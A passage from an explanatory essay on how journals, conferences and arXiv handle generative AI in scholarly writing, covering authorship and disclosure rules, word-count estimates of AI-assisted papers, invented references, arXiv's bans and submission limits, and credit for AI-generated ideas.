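Nearly all these bodies now agree that authors must be human and are responsible for everything in the paper. *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing* reproduces the Association for Computing Machinery's rule that an AI tool cannot be an author "under any conditions". A rare exception was a Stanford conference for research by AI agents, which required papers to list an AI as first author.

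The rules differ most on small uses. Suppose the ecologist who grew up speaking Japanese asks a model to correct the English in one paragraph of her finished review of drought and soil fungi, and to translate another from her Japanese notes. At *Science* she would declare the translation in the acknowledgments but not the correction, according to Manusights, a commercial guide for authors. ICLR would require her to declare both, and NeurIPS would require neither. Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* puts translation in the same class as spelling correction, since both work on text that someone has already written.

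*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes a threshold that David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini have proposed for disclosing AI use. Authors would have to disclose use that was "intentional and substantial", meaning that it produced evidence, analysis or content that affected the conclusions or directly shaped the text. Disclosure would be optional for editing, brainstorming or help finding references, and unnecessary for incidental uses such as a suggested phrase.

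Researchers already treat help with numbers in much this way. Nobody reports using a calculator to work out a percentage, but authors normally name the statistical software behind an analysis, often with its version, because a reader may need it to repeat the work. The calculator precedent therefore supports leaving copy-editing out of disclosure statements, but not leaving out a model that wrote the analysis code or chose which studies to include.

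### Estimating AI use from word counts

Disclosure statements are a poor guide to how many authors use AI, so researchers have looked for signs in the text. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted how many more abstracts contained certain words, such as "delves", than earlier trends predicted. They adapted the method statisticians had used to estimate the COVID-19 pandemic's toll, which was to count deaths above the number expected from earlier trends.

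*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), reports that in December 2025 the common word "these" appeared in 50% of the biomedical abstracts studied. The trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. If AI alone explains the difference, at least 17 in every 100 abstracts had help from it.

The true number must be higher, because some abstracts that had AI help would have contained "these" anyway. Out of 100 abstracts, 50 lack the word. People writing without AI leave it out 67% of the time. Even if all 50 were written without AI, there could be only about 75 such abstracts in total, since 67% of 75 is 50. So at least 25 of the 100 had AI help. The same calculation as a formula is

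(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25

Counting one word still misses many cases, because a model can edit an abstract without adding "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried different groups of words from a list of 379 and took the highest estimate that was statistically stable. For December 2025, their estimate was 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. In a simulation where they knew the true share, the method came within two percentage points of it.

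The estimate depends on what people would have written if ChatGPT had never existed, which gets harder to guess each year. Some writers may have picked up words that models use often by reading their output, which would raise the estimate, and others now avoid those words, which would lower it. The method also counts a paper the same whether a model rephrased a few sentences or wrote all of it.

Weixin Liang's group had tested detectors on essays by non-native speakers. For published papers, Liang and colleagues instead measured how often words appear in text produced by models, then worked out what mixture of human and AI text would match the papers. The results depend on which model the researchers use and what they ask it to do. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two groups using this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated the AI share at 18% and 35%.

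The table shows how much the estimates vary. All the figures are as Holzwarth and colleagues report them.

| Researchers | Texts | Period | Estimated share with AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Abstracts in the Nature group's journals | September 2024 | 9% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science preprint abstracts | September 2024 | 23% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 14% |
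| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2024 | 52% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% |

Kobak's 14% and the later 31% are for similar abstracts from the same year. They differ mostly because Kobak's study used the simple gap, like the 17 in the example, and presented it as a minimum.

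Authors don't seem to use AI mainly for the routine parts of a paper. In passages of equal length from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI use in 68% of discussion sections but only 32% of methods sections. The discussion is where authors interpret their results, so a model that rewords it could more easily change what the paper claims. Methods sections may have fewer places for the words AI models tend to overuse, in which case the true gap is smaller.

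### Seventy-six disclosures in 75,000 papers

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, compared this kind of estimate with what authors declared. They collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

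Signs of AI in the journals' abstracts grew about equally fast whether or not the journal had a policy. He and Bu's title presents this as a failure, but hardly any of the policies aimed to reduce AI use. Nearly 97% of the journals that required disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect those authors to use less of it. Many policies were also recent, and papers take months to appear.

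The disclosure figures are a fairer test, and they are much worse. Among 75,172 full papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76, about one in a thousand, whose methods or acknowledgments disclosed AI help with writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers in that period showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. With Holzwarth and colleagues' higher estimates for biomedical papers, the ratio would be well over 100 to 1.

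Some of those who did not disclose AI use broke no rule, since a journal may exempt copy-editing. He and Bu could not tell copy-editing from drafting. But about 70% of all the journals had an AI policy, and those journals published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use. If they also published about 70% of all the papers, having a policy did not make disclosure more likely.

At these rates, a reader learns almost nothing from a missing disclosure statement. If 89% of papers had AI help and fewer than one in 200 include a statement, about 89% of the papers without one also had help.

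### What researchers find acceptable

In a survey of 5,229 academics that *Nature* published in 2025, more than 90% thought that editing and translating papers with AI was acceptable under at least some conditions, Mirończuk reports. Respondents were more divided about using it to generate text. More than 60% opposed having AI write the first version of a peer review, but 57% favored letting it help a human reviewer, for example by answering questions about the manuscript.

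Far fewer respondents to the same survey, run in spring 2024, said they had done these things themselves: 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. By mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents to a smaller survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI for help with writing. Holzwarth and colleagues cite both surveys and suspect that people use AI more often than they admit.

Much like the undergraduates in Simkute and colleagues' study, these researchers accept using AI to help express the work but not to do it. The students had little guidance from their universities, and the researchers work under many different rules, so the norm may come more from how people think about honest work than from any policy.

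### For and against disclosure

Disclosure protects readers when AI has affected something they might want to check. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the code for an analysis can look for the kinds of mistakes models make. If researchers later find that one version of a model mistranslates a medical term, disclosures would show which papers to recheck. Readers could not get this information from the finished text.

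Disclosing the use of an AI tool can also reduce trust in the author. In a 2023 experiment by Paweł Niszczota and Paul Conway, which Mirończuk describes, 402 American adults judged researchers who had delegated part of a project to a language model or to a doctoral student. They rated delegating to the model as less moral than delegating to the student, trusted the researcher less with future projects, and expected less accurate work. The participants were not scientists, and nobody told them whether the researcher had checked the output. But an author filling in a disclosure form may expect reviewers to react the same way.

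In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu and colleagues (2026) argue that publishers treat disclosure as simple reporting, even though authors find it difficult and worry about how their AI use will look. Their tool takes authors through a form with different categories of use. This should help people who want to disclose but don't know what to write, though it can't remove the advantage of not disclosing.

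Authors who disclose that they used AI therefore risk a harsher review, while those who hide it are very unlikely to be caught. The University of Sydney gave up partial bans on AI in unsupervised essays because they put honest students at a similar disadvantage. Disclosure probably puts authors who write in a second language at more of a disadvantage, since they have the most reason to use the tools.

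Mirończuk mainly objects that even a complete disclosure may leave out what readers need to know. A statement that a model suggested some of the references does not show whether the author read them. He thinks responsible authors need "authorial warrant", his term for the ability to understand, justify and defend each claim they contribute. The ecologist could have a model collect 150 candidate papers and keep her warrant if she also searched elsewhere and judged each paper herself. If she relied on the model's assessment of which papers were sound, she would be delegating part of her judgment and would need some way to check the results.

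A good disclosure can at least show who did the thinking. The biologist Avasthi (2026) opens a blog post by explaining that she ranted to Claude about her grievances, had it organize them, then argued with it and rewrote whatever she disagreed with. Readers learn more from those two sentences than from "AI tools were used".

Journals would probably get more useful disclosure statements if they asked only about AI uses that affected a paper's claims. Authors would have fewer trivial uses to report, and disclosure might carry less stigma if it no longer covered everything from punctuation to conclusions. Editors would still have to trust authors to report their use truthfully.

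### References to papers that do not exist

The fake reference that Sharples got from GPT-3 in 2022 was a warning of what might happen. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often fake references appear in papers by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases of scholarly work. A small, steady share had always failed to match anything because of typing errors and obscure sources, so they counted only the increase since language models spread, using the same logic as counts of excess words.

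By August 2025, 0.27% of the references in a sample of published biomedical papers were invented. The rate was 0.39% on arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar repository for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Fake references are spread across many papers, which makes them harder to deal with than if they were concentrated in a few fraudulent ones. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by 0.1. Most of the authors presumably accepted a model's list without checking every item. They also tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, these papers' senior authors had previously published 62% fewer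 papers than those in a comparison group.

Invented references also misdirect credit, and models seem to attach famous names to them. When the named authors were real people, they had published on average 69% more papers than those named in comparable real references.

Existing checks stop only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% got past arXiv's moderators, who do not set out to check references. The researchers also followed biology preprints containing invented references into journals, and found that 85% of those references remained in the published versions. Every major publisher says that authors are responsible for their references, but evidently neither authors nor reviewers check them all.

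The authors could have avoided most of these invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found no formal references in 3,030 answers to prompts that had not asked for any. When prompts asked for references, only 16.5% were accurate, but 95.6% of those that at least three models gave were accurate. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found that specialized search tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each one. They sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues' method would miss that error, and a reviewer can catch it only by reading the cited paper.

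### arXiv's bans and limits

Most scholarly rules on AI depend on authors' honesty, but arXiv has recently adopted some that do not. It has long required authors to report significant use of AI and take full responsibility for their papers. In autumn 2025 it stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers unless they had already passed peer review, because language models had made them "fast and easy to write" (quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*).

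In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they have not checked, FlowingData (2026) reports. The moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or a note from the model to fill in the real numbers. They look for such evidence with software and accept complaints from readers, according to CERN Courier (2026).

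Moderators can enforce this rule from the finished paper, without knowing how the author wrote it, which is also the advantage of Middlebury's rule against citing Wikipedia. It punishes only careless use of AI. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest why. A cheat who checks the references would also escape, since that is enough to remove the most obvious evidence.

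arXiv also struggled with the number of papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October, each person may submit at most two papers a month, including any that are rejected, and have at most three under consideration at once. arXiv calls this a stopgap while it works out good practice for authors with advanced tools.

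The limit applies regardless of a paper's quality or whether its author used AI, so nobody has to detect AI use. Avasthi complains that how much science enters the record each month now depends on how much time volunteer moderators can spare, rather than on how much science people are doing. She is right that the limit hurts productive researchers, but someone has to read what they submit, and arXiv had not found enough people to do it.

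### Credit for ideas

All these rules assume that people have the ideas and AI helps with the rest, an assumption that had begun to fail by late 2026. On 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song's *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and their algorithm finds it in time proportional to the size of the network. In a passage quoted in Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

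If a colleague had supplied all the main ideas, leaving her name off the paper would have been a serious breach of scholarly ethics. Journals' rules forbid listing the model as an author, so the only listed authors are people who say they did not think of the algorithm. Authorship has usually combined credit for the ideas with responsibility for the claims, but these authors have accepted the responsibility while giving most of the credit to the model.

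Calculator norms don't cover whether a machine deserves credit for an idea, because a person who used a calculator had already chosen the sum. The closest precedent may be the four-color theorem, the theorem that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked far more cases than a person could. Mathematicians argued about whether to trust a proof that nobody could check by hand, but not about who had proved it, because Appel and Haken had devised the method.

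Neil Levy also criticizes the rule against AI authors on philosophical grounds. In Mirończuk's summary, Levy argues that often no single person in a large collaboration can answer for the whole paper, so an AI's inability to do so is a weak reason to exclude it. Mirończuk replies that each author needs to answer only for their own part, which a model still cannot do. This is a reasonable defense of the rule, but it addresses only who can be responsible for a proof, not who should get a job or a prize for one.

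Khanna, Putterman and Song's statement is the best available answer to that, and it depends on their candor. Under most disclosure rules, authors report how they used a tool, and they could do so truthfully without saying whose idea it was. A less honest researcher with the same algorithm could have claimed a major discovery. The temptation to take credit is much greater for an idea than for an edited paragraph, because hiring committees reward ideas.

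Researchers may come to value other contributions more. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects that asking what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators. He wants them to decide for themselves what is worth proving and talking about. Briggle and Mitcham made a similar objection to the idea that customs must catch up with machines.

Explaining a result may also earn more credit than it used to. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of hundreds of results, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. A computer had checked that proof, but at first no person understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help", her husband reports in *The Mathocalypse*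 (Aaronson, 2026). Since the proof had already been checked, readers needed the prose only to explain why the theorem was true.

Khanna, Putterman and Song did that work for their own algorithm. They described something close to the reverse of the usual calculator comparison, in which a person has the idea and a machine does the tedious part. Their field has not settled how to respond. In early December, three computer scientists were circulating a survey on how FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, should change.
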